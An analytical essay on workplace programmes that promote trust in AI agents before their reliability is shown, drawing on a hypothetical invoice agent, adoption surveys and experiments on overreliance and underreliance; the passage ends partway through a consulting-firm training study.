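# Workplace programmes that build trust in AI before its reliability is shown

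## What trust, reliance and reliability mean

Many employers now give their staff AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and take actions such as changing files or sending messages. To encourage their use, employers run adoption programmes that combine messages, training, in-house champions, incentives and targets. These programmes aim partly to raise trust, since staff tend to avoid tools they distrust. They may also lead staff to depend on an agent before anyone has shown that it works well enough. Judging how likely this is requires distinguishing between trust, reliance and reliability, which people mix up in everyday speech.

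In a hypothetical accounts department, an AI agent reads supplier invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and schedules the payment. The agent's reliability is how often it does a defined kind of task correctly under the conditions in which the department uses it, which here is 95% of the time. The staff's trust is their belief about that rate, which they think is 98%. Their reliance is what they do with the agent's work, such as letting a payment go out without opening the invoice. If the company takes on suppliers who send handwritten invoices, the agent's reliability may drop, whatever the staff believe.

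A three-point gap means that the agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 invoices where the staff expect 20. Whether that does harm depends on what a check costs and what it saves. Suppose a check takes £2 of a clerk's time and always reveals a mistake, and a mistake that slips through costs £60 to put right. Checking then saves money if more than one invoice in thirty is wrong, an error rate of about 3.3%. The clerks should check, because the true rate is 5%, but a sensible clerk who believes it is 2% will stop. If each mistake cost £200, the threshold would be 1%, so the clerks would check anyway and their wrong belief would do no harm.

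Reliance takes more than one form. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them in a trivia tournament that teamed 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents. Players delegated when they let an agent answer on its own, before anyone had seen the answer, and adopted when they read an agent's suggestion and decided to take it. The invoice clerks delegate if payments go out overnight before anyone checks the matches, and adopt if they look at each proposed match and approve it.

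Overreliance means accepting AI output that one should have checked or rejected. Underreliance means rejecting, redoing or avoiding output that one should have used. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines overreliance more narrowly, as accepting advice that turns out to be incorrect. That definition works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows every answer, but in an accounts department it would count every AI mistake that staff missed as overreliance, including mistakes that would have cost more to find than to fix.

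### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, long before AI agents, Parasuraman and Riley gave the two failures, in automation generally, the names that researchers still use. Misuse is overreliance on a machine, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Suppose the invoice agent also flags suspected fraud, one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the agent wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. Even if it catches the fraud, about 20 of every 21 flags are false, and the clerks will soon stop reading them.

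Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate work without due regard for how people will perform when working with the machine. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The category matters here because it places part of the responsibility on designers and managers rather than on workers alone. A manager comes close to abuse by setting a usage target (a required or rewarded level of AI use) for an agent that nobody has tested.

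Misuse includes two habits, automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works, which leads people to miss its failures. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), recount how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Experiments have reproduced such lapses, mostly in people who had other duties at the same time. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A clerk might show complacency by not looking at a payment run at all, or bias by seeing that the agent has marked an invoice as matched and not opening the purchase order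 to check.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See's review gives the standard account of how much trust is appropriate. It defines trust as an attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is based on beliefs and influences intentions, though time pressure and other constraints may prevent a person from acting on those intentions. For the clerks, it is useful to isolate the belief because we can compare it with a measured number. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's real capability. The clerks' belief of 98% is overtrust because the true figure is 95%. A belief of 80% would be distrust.

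Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong in particular cases. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose nine in ten invoices are routine and the agent gets 99% of those right, but only 59% of the rest, which are credit notes and part deliveries. Its overall accuracy is 95%. A clerk who expects 95% accuracy on every invoice trusts the agent slightly too little on the routine ones and far too much on the others. Of the 50 mistakes in 1,000 invoices, 41 are among the 100 that aren't routine, so a clerk who knew this could find most of the mistakes by checking a tenth of the invoices. Trust also has to change over time, since an agent may get better or worse after an update.

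People can be this precise about how they rely on AI. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, teams could mute an agent so that it couldn't answer on its own, and still read its suggestions in the rounds where humans gave the final answer. Part of the practical difficulty is that someone must be able to say what a correct result is, which is easier for an invoice than for a strategy memo.

Lee and See group the bases of trust under performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, here the agent's record on past invoices. Process is how it works, for instance whether it compares line items or only totals. Purpose is why its designer built it and whether people are using it as intended. People often use evidence of one kind to judge another. For example, a clerk who hears that the company bought the agent for this job may infer that it does the job well.

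That inference is questionable at the start of a rollout. Lee and See observe that someone meeting a new machine may have a clear statement of its purpose but little history of its performance, so early trust can depend on purpose alone. In one experiment they cite, operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with high trust based on that purpose. Hearsay can have a similar effect. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in another experiment they cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown. A launch message from the finance director or praise from an enthusiastic colleague can raise trust in the invoice agent without changing its error rate.

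Lee and See's first piece of design advice is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." An adoption programme that measures its success by rising trust scores is designed for greater trust. But the same review contains a good argument for such programmes. People don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and go on distrusting it. This problem is worst with automation that takes actions, because operators can't watch it perform unless they hand it the work. Staff may need some push to use a system before they can gather any evidence of their own.

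### Trust in the tool and trust in the employer

A clerk may think highly of the finance director and poorly of the invoice agent, or the reverse. Research on organisations also separates trust in a supervisor from trust in the organisation. Lee and See cite work showing that the first depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, and the second on whether people feel that the organisation supports them and treats them justly. Both kinds of trust are different from a belief about how often software matches an invoice to the right order.

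Surveys and consultants often use "trust" for all of this. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption in the Workplace Accelerates, but Trust Gap Remains* (2026) reports a survey in which 62% of US workers used generative AI professionally, up from 46% a year before, while 78% of employees were concerned about AI's impact. Its "trust gap" covers confidence in AI, worry about its effects, and missing policies, training and leadership practices. In McKinsey's *AI transformations run on trust*, trust mainly means employees trusting their leaders enough to change how they work, and the article cites as encouraging a poll in which 78% of employees trusted their employer "to do what is right". Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise* reports that 55% trust their employer to be open about whether AI could cost jobs or change roles. These are reasonable questions, but the answers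 don't show whether a particular agent should be checked less.

Workers can also feel differently about AI than about management. FM magazine's *Workers generally at ease with tech; about half don’t trust senior leaders* describes a PwC survey of nearly 50,000 workers. More of them felt curious (50%) or excited (41%) than worried (26%) about what AI might do to their roles, but only 51% trusted senior executives. An employee asked "do you trust AI at work?" may also answer about a chatbot that the company didn't choose. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 70% of employees use free public tools, while 42% use tools that their employer provides.

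The two kinds of trust probably affect each other. Staff who trust their employer may assume that it would not have rolled out an agent that didn't work. That assumption is reasonable if the employer has tested the agent properly. Otherwise, staff are trusting the agent because they trust their employer, without evidence that the agent works.

### Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

Most employers measure trust by asking people about it, but the answers are a weak guide to what people do. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The correlation across people was quite low on average, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised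 dependence.

Some studies find a closer link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between questionnaire trust and following an AI's recommendation. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Trust still accounts for only about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence modestly predicted reliance, but the other dimensions of trust did not.

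People may also rely on a system that they rate badly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the screen showed the right answer after each one. The students rated this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet they followed its advice on 61% of the final questions. They had felt least sure of their answers to those questions, and they weren't paid for being right. In a later experiment, where the final question was one each person had answered correctly and with confidence, they followed the advice 21% of the time. This fits Lee and See's point that reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust. A new clerk who has never matched an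 invoice by hand may follow an agent they distrust because they have no better way to decide.

People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust, as Raees and Papangelis note. A clerk with 400 invoices to clear by Friday is in that position. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence but relied on it more than on human experts, partly because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. Such pressures may help to explain why a ManpowerGroup survey, reported in *AI adoption is accelerating, but confidence is collapsing* (Angelo, 2026), found workers using AI more as their confidence fell. People can also trust a system without relying on it. A clerk who trusts the agent completely will still open every large invoice if company rules demand a second signature.

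### Four claims that could each be false

The case against building trust early depends on four claims all being true, and each claim needs its own evidence.

1. Adoption programmes raise trust in the agent. They might raise only trust in the employer, or nothing at all. There may also be little left to raise: in one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the language model won people over in 83% of first disagreements, before it had any track record with them.

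2. Higher trust reduces checking. The low correlations give reason for doubt. A usage target complicates matters further, because it can increase reliance while leaving everyone's beliefs as they were, and an employer who watched only the trust scores would miss it.

3. Less checking lets more errors through. This is false if the agent hardly ever errs on the invoices that people stop checking, if the clerks were missing its mistakes anyway, or if a later control catches them.

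4. Experience does not correct the mistake in time. Here feedback decides a great deal. When Jones and colleagues showed people the right answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record later persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a record of constant error 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. An accounts department gets some feedback for nothing, but it is lopsided. A supplier who receives too little rings up; a supplier who receives the money twice may keep quiet until the auditors arrive.

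## How adoption programmes raise trust, and the case for doing so

Adoption programmes usually combine several methods that influence different beliefs. When a company introduces an AI agent to process invoices, a message from the finance director may convince clerks that the company is serious about it, and a workshop may convince them that they can use it. Few of these methods give staff evidence of how often the agent is right.

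### What each instrument changes

Leaders' messages mainly change what staff believe about the company's intentions. McKinsey's *How to close the agentic adoption gap* describes five stages, from making staff aware of agents to building their use into incentives and promotion. It recommends that leaders use agents visibly in their own work and say publicly when they overruled one and why. Deloitte (2026) cites Cisco research in which employees were twice as likely to use AI if their leaders did. Some of that difference may come from the work itself, since both leaders and staff would use AI more in a department whose work suits it.

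A finance director who tells the clerks that she uses AI for her board papers gives them no information about how well it handles credit notes. If she adds that she had to correct the agent twice because it misread a currency, they learn something about where to check for errors.

Profiles of successful users show staff that people like them benefit from the tool. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* recommends that leaders celebrate adoption with success stories and recognition. Such stories can be true and still mislead people about reliability, because the employer chooses which ones to tell. If 100 employees each tried an agent once, and it failed a third of the time, about 67 would have a success to describe.

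Question sessions bring out worries that staff might otherwise keep to themselves. McKinsey describes employees who don't know where to start with agents and are afraid to admit it. Others fear that they will still be responsible if they act on an agent's wrong answer, and McKinsey calls that fear rational. A session can make basic questions feel normal, and someone from IT can explain where client data goes if they know. But nobody can tell staff how often the agent is wrong unless someone has measured it.

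Unlike most adoption programmes, prompting workshops can make an agent more reliable as well as more trusted, because they improve the instructions people give it. McKinsey describes a technology company that placed a coach with every five to ten employees in its engineering teams to work on prompting and on how the engineers reviewed output. Employers also use workshops to win over doubters. Deloitte's account of introducing a generative AI tool in its Dutch firm mentions training and workshops "for teams that remained sceptical". A sceptical team may have misunderstood the tool or tried it on work it does badly.

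Champions are colleagues who promote the tool from inside a team. A global bank described in McKinsey's article recruited more than 2,000 of them. They toured offices to demonstrate tools, held office hours and gave short demonstrations of particular uses. They were meant to make experimenting feel normal and to report where adoption was stalling. McKinsey argues that champions need to be practised users, such as a colleague who has cut the preparation of a promotional calendar from two days to two hours. That example is persuasive evidence that the tool saves time, but the team would also need to know whether the calendar was right.

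Usage targets and rewards act directly on behaviour. DBS, a Singaporean bank, gave staff reward points for joining digital experiments and built measures of digital transformation into appraisals and pay, according to Deloitte's 2026 article. In *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage*, Deloitte describes a technology company that brought data on AI into performance reviews, and concedes that this might raise productivity or erode trust. McKinsey criticises companies that count log-ins, licences and prompts without checking whether the work has improved.

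Habits can also form without a target. At the software company Atlassian, which put AI agents into its induction of new staff, average weekly AI use among new hires rose from 57% to 93%, according to Deloitte's 2026 article. The rise shows that a company can quickly change how much people use AI, but it doesn't measure how well the new hires judged the AI's output.

### Deloitte's pilot with 750 consultants

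Deloitte tried several of these instruments together in a pilot with 750 consultants, which *Harvard Business Review* described in January 2025. The pilot included profiles of savvy users, question sessions and practical workshops, according to *If you want your team to use gen AI, focus on trust* (2025), a summary by the department-store association IADS. It focused particularly on worries about data protection and output quality. Perceptions of the tool's reliability rose by 49%, understanding of its transparency by 52%, and average visits per user by 65%.

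This is some evidence that a programme can change beliefs about a tool, not only feelings about an employer. However, IADS's summary includes no measurement of the tool's accuracy. Suppose the consultants first thought the tool was right 60% of the time and later 89%, a rise of about 49%. If the true figure was 90%, the programme corrected a serious underestimate, but if it was 70%, the programme replaced an underestimate of 10 points with an overestimate of 19. The published rise would be the same in both cases.

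Part of the rise may have been justified, because consultants who learned to write better prompts would have got better answers. Visit counts can't be used to tell, since someone who needs four visits to get one good answer adds as many visits as someone who gets a good answer each time.

The summary also mentions no comparison group, so some of the change might have happened anyway as people got used to the tool. It is unclear, too, which part of the programme caused the change. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, credits the 65% rise to networks of champions, while IADS credits the whole effort to build trust. An employer that copied only the champion networks might see a much smaller rise.

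### What the TrustID scores measure

The pilot's four factors of trust (reliability, capability, transparency and humanity) come from TrustID, Deloitte's survey measure. Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025) applies it to generative AI, using answers that about 17,000 workers gave between May and July 2025. Respondents say whether they agree that their employer's AI tools deliver consistently, produce accurate and unbiased output, explain themselves in plain language, and support workers' specific needs. The score for each factor is the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree, so it runs from -100 to +100.

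A score of 14 could mean that 57% agree and 43% disagree, or that 20% agree, 6% disagree and the rest have no view. The score also has no correct value, because the questions cover whatever AI tools the employer provides, which may include an excellent invoice agent and a poor chatbot. The survey doesn't compare the answers with how well each tool performs, so a rise in the score could be good or bad.

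Workers whose employers offered hands-on training scored 35 for trust in generative AI, against 14 for those whose employers did not, a difference Deloitte reports as 144% higher trust. But the two groups, of 2,435 and 9,835 workers, were not randomly assigned. Employers that pay for training may also buy better tools, and workers who like AI may be more likely to notice that their employer offers training.

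The survey's other comparisons make a common cause plausible. Among workers whose employers offered training, 46% had high trust, against 27% of the rest. The figures were 45% and 26% for employers' integration of AI with existing tools, and 43% and 25% for a user-friendly interface. It would be odd for three such different things to have almost the same effect, so they may all be signs of an employer that introduces technology well. The difference was smallest for recommendations and guidance from colleagues, the item most similar to champions, at 38% against 29%.

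#### The 89% fall

The most quoted TrustID figure is an 89% fall in trust in AI agents. *Bridging the AI Trust Gap* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reports this figure for employees in general, but it applies to frontline staff, whose score fell from about 14 points to 2 between May and July 2025. Scores for other groups, some from the November edition of Deloitte's *Workforce Trust with AI* (2025), show how much the percentage change depends on a group's starting score.

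| Trust in AI agents | May 2025 | July 2025 | Fall in points | Fall as Deloitte reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline staff | 14 | 2 | 12 | 89% |
| Corporate staff | 26 | 15 | 11 | 44% |
| All staff | 18 | 7 | 11 | 61% |

Frontline and corporate staff lost about the same number of points. Percentages make little sense for a score that can pass through zero. Another 12-point fall, from 2 to -10, would count as a fall of 600%. The whole frontline drop could have come from 6% of workers switching from agreeing to disagreeing. With more than 1,000 frontline respondents each month, the drop is probably too large to be chance, but it is much less dramatic than the headline suggests.

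The November edition adds data up to October. Trust in generative AI fell from 24 in February to 12 in September, then recovered to 16 in October. The data on agents stop in July, so they don't show whether trust in agents also recovered. General managers had the highest trust in generative AI, at 38, and people who work in risk had the lowest, at 3. Only 56 respondents worked in risk, but the result suggests that people whose job is to look for failures may trust the tools least.

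#### Why high scores don't show good use

Deloitte presents trust as a driver of adoption. In the November edition, workers with high trust in their employer's generative AI were 3.3 times as likely to use it daily, and they saved 2.3 times as many hours a week. But the use may have caused the trust, since people who find a tool useful will come to trust it. Use also changed little when trust fell. Between the May–July and August–October surveys, trust fell by 29%, while the share of workers who used the AI available to them fell only from 71% to 69%.

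Hours saved are an awkward measure of success here because skipping checks also saves time. A clerk who stopped opening purchase orders would be counted among the high-trust workers who benefit most, even if this led to duplicate payments that came to light only later.

Trusting AI to be consistent may go with worse work. Deloitte reports that the clothing company Gap Inc. studied how its workers thought about AI. Those who saw it as a probabilistic collaborator that needs context and feedback produced better individual work than those who expected reliable, consistent output on demand. TrustID, however, gives AI tools a higher score when workers agree that they deliver "consistently and dependably". Gap's finding is a correlation, and better workers may have a more accurate picture of AI to begin with. Still, it gives employers a reason not to assume that the workers who score AI highest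 use it best.

Another Deloitte publication, *Generative AI trust actions correlate with better risk management and bigger rewards*, uses trust in a more helpful sense. It identifies "trust builders" by what an organisation does, including how much it works on data, security and reducing hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact). Reducing hallucinations makes a tool more trustworthy even if nobody's opinion of it changes. The publication reports that trust builders do better, but a manager who responds with a poster campaign is not copying what they did.

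### The case for building trust

The people who run these programmes have a strong practical case, because an agent that nobody uses costs money and produces nothing. In Fortune (2025), a McKinsey partner said 71% of companies were using generative AI somewhere, but fewer than 10% of its uses got past the pilot stage. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* reports that 84% of organisations are increasing their investment in AI, but only 20% see a meaningful effect on revenue.

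Distrust of the invoice agent can be expensive. Suppose matching an invoice by hand costs £5 of a clerk's time and checking the agent's match costs £2. For 1,000 invoices, checking every match costs £2,000. If the clerks distrust the agent so much that they redo every match, the cost is £5,000. If they accept every match unchecked, the 50 mistakes cost £60 each, or £3,000 in total. Compared with checking every match, total distrust wastes £3,000 and blind trust wastes £1,000. Blind trust becomes the more expensive failure once a mistake costs more than £100, so an employer has to estimate that cost to know which failure is worse.

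McKinsey argues that companies spend too little on the human side of AI adoption. It says that for every dollar successful companies spend on agent technology, they spend five on capability building and adoption and three on redesigning processes. In a Deloitte survey of 501 US leaders in spring 2026, half said their organisations weren't making the necessary investments in AI-related workforce change. ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Barometer 2026* (2026) found that 56% of workers had received no recent training.

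Leaving people to learn to use AI on their own can also be unfair. McKinsey (2026) describes encouragement as one of the strongest predictors of adoption. It also reports that women earlier in their careers receive less support in using AI, although they worry more about how it will affect their roles.

#### Trust as a precondition

Practitioners often go further and argue that trust has to come first. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* calls trust "a precondition for adoption, not a byproduct". In an article for the Syndeo Institute, Emily Werner of Deloitte wrote that successful AI transformations need trusting humans as well as trustworthy machines. The best argument for this view is Lee and See's point that people can't learn about a system they never use.

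But people do use AI that they have doubts about. Morning Consult research, reported by WORKTECH Academy, found that the share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while trust in AI companies declined. Staff resistance may also not be the main obstacle. In a survey of 1,600 business leaders by the software company Celonis, reported by UNLEASH (2026), 6% named resistance to change as the top hurdle to getting a return on AI, the smallest share for any hurdle.

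Leaders worry more that AI will get things wrong. Deloitte's *Overcoming Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a set of slides on the case for trust, includes a survey of 2,773 respondents about what could most slow the adoption of generative AI. The most common answer, at 35%, was mistakes with real-world consequences. A general loss of trust because of bias, hallucinations and inaccuracy came fourth, at 29%, and those causes are also faults in the AI.

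Not everyone needs more trust in AI. In an Irish survey by Deloitte, 34% of people who used generative AI agreed that it "always produces accurate responses". A company-wide campaign would reach these people as well as the sceptics.

#### Unapproved tools

Another argument is that staff who distrust the approved tool will turn to something worse. In the May–July TrustID survey, 43% of workers with generative AI available at work used tools their employer hadn't approved, either alongside or instead of the approved ones. This matters for reliability as well as confidentiality. An employer can test its own invoice agent, limit what it does and record its mistakes, but it can't do this with a chatbot on a clerk's phone.

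Distrust explains only some of this behaviour. Most of the 43% also used approved tools, and just 4% of workers used only unapproved ones. Deloitte asked those who used unapproved tools why they did so. 45% said these tools were easier to access, 42% that they were more familiar, and 37% that they were better and more accurate. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* later attributed the 43% to "a lack of guidance", which was not among the survey's reported reasons. By the autumn, the share using unapproved tools had fallen to 37%, although trust in the employer's generative AI had also fallen.

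If the 37% who prefer unapproved tools for their accuracy are right, persuading them to trust the approved one would make their work worse. The employer should compare the tools, and perhaps buy the better one. If the workers are wrong, it would be good to show them the results.

#### Doubts that go out of date

AI also improves quickly, so scepticism that was once justified can soon be out of date. A clerk who saw an invoice agent fail on credit notes in January may still be avoiding it in June, after an update has fixed the problem. *Overcoming Barriers to AI Adoption* makes the same point about whole companies, with a chart showing a widening gap between the capability of AI models and organisations' ability to use them.

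This is a good reason to tell staff when an agent has improved, and to ask doubters to try it again. But test results go out of date just as quickly, because an update that fixes credit notes may break something else, so the clerk needs to know how the June version did on June's invoices.

#### Trust in leaders

McKinsey's *AI transformations run on trust*, from August 2026, makes the case more carefully. It reports a survey in which trust in the organisation and its leaders was one of the strongest predictors of readiness to use AI. Organisations with more trust also reported getting more value from AI. People with low trust in their organisation's support were 1.5 times as likely to feel anxious about AI-related changes as people with high trust. About one in five respondents felt this anxiety, as did one in four middle managers.

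McKinsey warns leaders not to rely on reassurance. A promise that no jobs will be cut may calm people for a while, but the first redundancy will destroy trust in whoever made it. McKinsey recommends that leaders present a clear plan that admits what they don't know, spend time with teams, invest in people's careers, and train managers at every level to have these conversations. An employer could do all of this without making any claims about how well an agent works.

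Trust in leaders may help staff catch an agent's mistakes. McKinsey argues that employees discuss mistakes more openly when they think leaders want to learn rather than judge. If that is right, a clerk who trusts her manager is more likely to report that the agent paid a supplier twice. Someone who fears blame may quietly correct the payment, so nobody else learns what to look for.

Readiness to use AI is different from skill in judging its output, and the survey can't show that trust caused either the readiness or the value. Well-run companies probably have more trusted leaders and more successful projects of every kind. McKinsey and Deloitte also sell advice on AI adoption, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that companies should spend more on it.

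### What underreliance costs

An experiment provides better evidence that people can rely on AI too little. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers in the United States to sort blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. For each of 50 images, a worker chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch if the two differed. Almog told everyone, accurately, that the AI was right 85% of the time. Almog also told them that a human resources specialist would score their records to help decide who was invited back at double the pay.

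The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was private switched to its answer on 30.5% of images. Those whose reliance was visible switched on 26.2%, or 14% less often, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1% for the private group. When Almog simulated overriding the AI at random in 14% of the cases where the private group had followed it, accuracy fell by almost the same amount, so the visible group had not become more selective about when to follow the AI.

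Both groups did worse than the AI alone. Workers could have scored about 85% by accepting every recommendation, but even the private group scored about six percentage points lower. In that group, 24.7% of workers beat 85% by combining their judgement with the AI's. Making reliance visible cut that share to 18.5%.

#### Why the workers held back

Almog explains the result with a simple model, in which *p* is a worker's confidence in her own answer and *κ* is the chance that the AI is right, here 85%. If only accuracy matters and the two disagree, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. But suppose she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI by an amount *λ*, measured in units of accuracy. Switching then gains her *κ* − *p* and loses her *λ*, so she switches only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*.

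The penalty that workers feared was real. Almog later asked returning workers to score one another's records, and paid them according to how accurate their chosen partners were. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about one point, but each one of reliance lowered it by 0.36. If a worker expected the specialist to score the same way, *λ* would be 0.36 and her cutoff would fall from 85% to 49%. She would then do best to keep an answer she was only 50% sure of, even though the AI was right 85% of the time.

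An adoption programme that only praised the AI would have done little for these workers, since they already knew how accurate it was. Telling them that the specialist had been assured of their strong track records made no difference either. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. When Almog let workers choose which trait their public feedback would highlight, 25.8% of those who expected it to reveal whether they used AI more than average chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of the private group.

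An employer with this problem could stop showing managers how often each person accepts the AI's output, or could persuade them that accepting good output shows judgement. A usage target would also encourage workers to accept the AI's output, but it could easily make them accept too much. In Almog's model, a reward for reliance makes *λ* negative and raises the cutoff above 85%, so workers accept the AI's answer even when their own is more likely to be right, which also lowers accuracy.

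#### Overriding better advice

Reputation is only one reason for underreliance. Almog cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts in which professionals underused AI recommendations, and notes that researchers mostly blame overconfidence and other errors in how people weigh evidence. The pattern is usually called algorithm aversion, a term for which he cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). People may overreact to a single bad recommendation from an algorithm.

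This overreaction would be very harmful with a good agent. The invoice agent is right 95% of the time, but it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in a clerk's first 20 invoices. A clerk who gave up on it after one mistake would probably stop using it within the first morning. Almog tried to prevent this by warning his workers that the AI could do well on images that people find difficult and still miss ones that look easy.

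Almog's experiment is good evidence that people sometimes need to rely on AI more, but the conditions were favourable. No worker was more accurate than the AI before seeing its recommendations, every image had a known answer, and mistakes harmed nobody. Most importantly, Almog knew the AI's accuracy before he told anyone about it, and only because of this could he call the workers' behaviour underreliance. An employer needs to know how accurate its own AI is before it can say the same of its clerks.

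## Whether promotion and training change how people use an AI

Almog told his workers how accurate their AI was. Employers often tell staff something vaguer and more flattering, as in Deloitte's pilot, where consultants' opinion of the tool improved but the published summary doesn't give its accuracy. A rollout like that can't show whether praise misleads people. Researchers can test this by keeping a machine's reliability constant and varying only what they say about it.

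### Overstating a machine's reliability

The best-known result of this kind counts against the worry. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people an automated aid that was right 75% of the time, to use while they handled another task. They told some people that the aid was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. Before they used the aid, each group's expectations matched the figure it had been given.

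One experiment ran for two days and another for four. After the first day, people who had heard that the aid was 90% reliable judged its reliability about right, while those who had heard 60% kept underrating it until the end. The groups differed little in how they used the aid, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience.

On this evidence, a finance director who exaggerates the invoice agent's accuracy does little damage, because the clerks soon learn how accurate it is and until then work much as they would have anyway. Underselling the agent seems to do longer-lasting harm, which supports employers who worry about scepticism.

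But this aid was wrong a quarter of the time, so people had plenty of chances to notice its errors. Someone who expects 90% reliability would expect two errors in 20 cases, but with 75% reliability they would see about five. The invoice agent makes far fewer mistakes, so a clerk's first morning with it could easily seem to confirm an exaggerated claim.

A favourable description can also raise expectations. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) reports on a project for the tractor maker Deere & Company about how communication affects whether people accept new technology. The researchers first asked 53 students how often automated systems in general work as intended, and the average answer was about 89%. About ten minutes later, the students heard either a favourable or an unfavourable description of a warehouse management system, covering the company's history,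 the technology, the amount of testing and the expected performance. Those who heard the favourable description expected the system to work 95% of the time, compared with 72% for those who heard the unfavourable one.

Most of that gap came from the unfavourable description, which lowered expectations by about 16 points, while the favourable one raised them by only five. The students already expected machines to work, and Mayer and colleagues suggest one reason may be that people judge unfamiliar systems by familiar ones, such as cash machines and calculators, which rarely fail. If the clerks think of the invoice agent as being like a calculator, they may overtrust it before any adoption programme begins.

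Mayer and colleagues then looked at behaviour. In one experiment, 21 students used a simulated tractor with a system that warned of obstacles. Some heard that the system was a prototype, others that it was highly reliable and proven in industry, and a third group heard a standard account of the errors it might make. The system was equally reliable for every group, and the researchers counted how often each student checked it. A larger experiment used a simulated warehouse and included older adults. Together, the experiments showed that descriptions changed how much people depended on the automation. The effect lasted through some early successes and failures, then faded as people gained experience.

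In both sets of experiments, what people were told easily changed their expectations, and experience gradually weakened exaggerated ones. Behaviour changed for a time in the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, but hardly at all in those by Barg-Walkow and Rogers. Timing may explain some of this difference, since an effect that fades with use is easier to see in the first trials than over several days. Even a temporary effect could matter in a rollout, because staff would check the agent least in the early weeks, when the employer knows least about it.

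#### Early experience

Seeing how a machine performs at the start may affect people more than hearing about it. Mayer and colleagues describe an experiment by Chappell (1997) in which some people spent a day using an automated system that never failed. The next day, they and a group of newcomers used a version that was 90% reliable. Fewer of the experienced people than of the newcomers noticed its first failures.

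An employer could produce the same effect by accident. If a pilot gives the invoice agent only routine invoices, and it gets 99% of them right, the clerks will see an almost perfect record before the first credit note comes in. Nobody will have told them anything false, and the pilot might look like a careful way to begin.

Labels seem to matter less. In a luggage-screening experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), which Mayer and colleagues also describe, people used an automated aid that the researchers called either an expert or a novice. The label made no difference when the aid was 90% reliable. At 70%, people at first followed the "expert" more than the "novice", but relied on it less after seeing it make mistakes.

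Some evidence also suggests that being honest about a system's flaws helps people keep using it when it is reliable enough to be worth using. In a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu, pilots who knew that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after an error than pilots who didn't know. A clerk who has heard that the agent gets about one invoice in 20 wrong has less reason to give up on it after the first mistake.

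### A short training that didn't help

Adoption programmes also train people, and an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggests that training can make their work worse. Researchers from BCG, Harvard Business School and other universities ran the experiment with 758 consultants in May and June 2023. The working paper appeared that September, and the journal *Organization Science* published the research in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026).

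For 373 of the consultants, the researchers chose a task on which they expected GPT-4, OpenAI's model of the time, to mislead people. The consultants received interviews with insiders at a clothing company and a spreadsheet of financial data on its three brands. They had up to an hour to write a note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue, a question with one right answer. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 after a short training. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, who describe the experiment for BCG, say the training covered GPT-4's limitations and how to prompt it.

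Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who used GPT-4 and had the training. The consultants had good reason to try, since strong performance earned recognition that reached the committee overseeing their careers.

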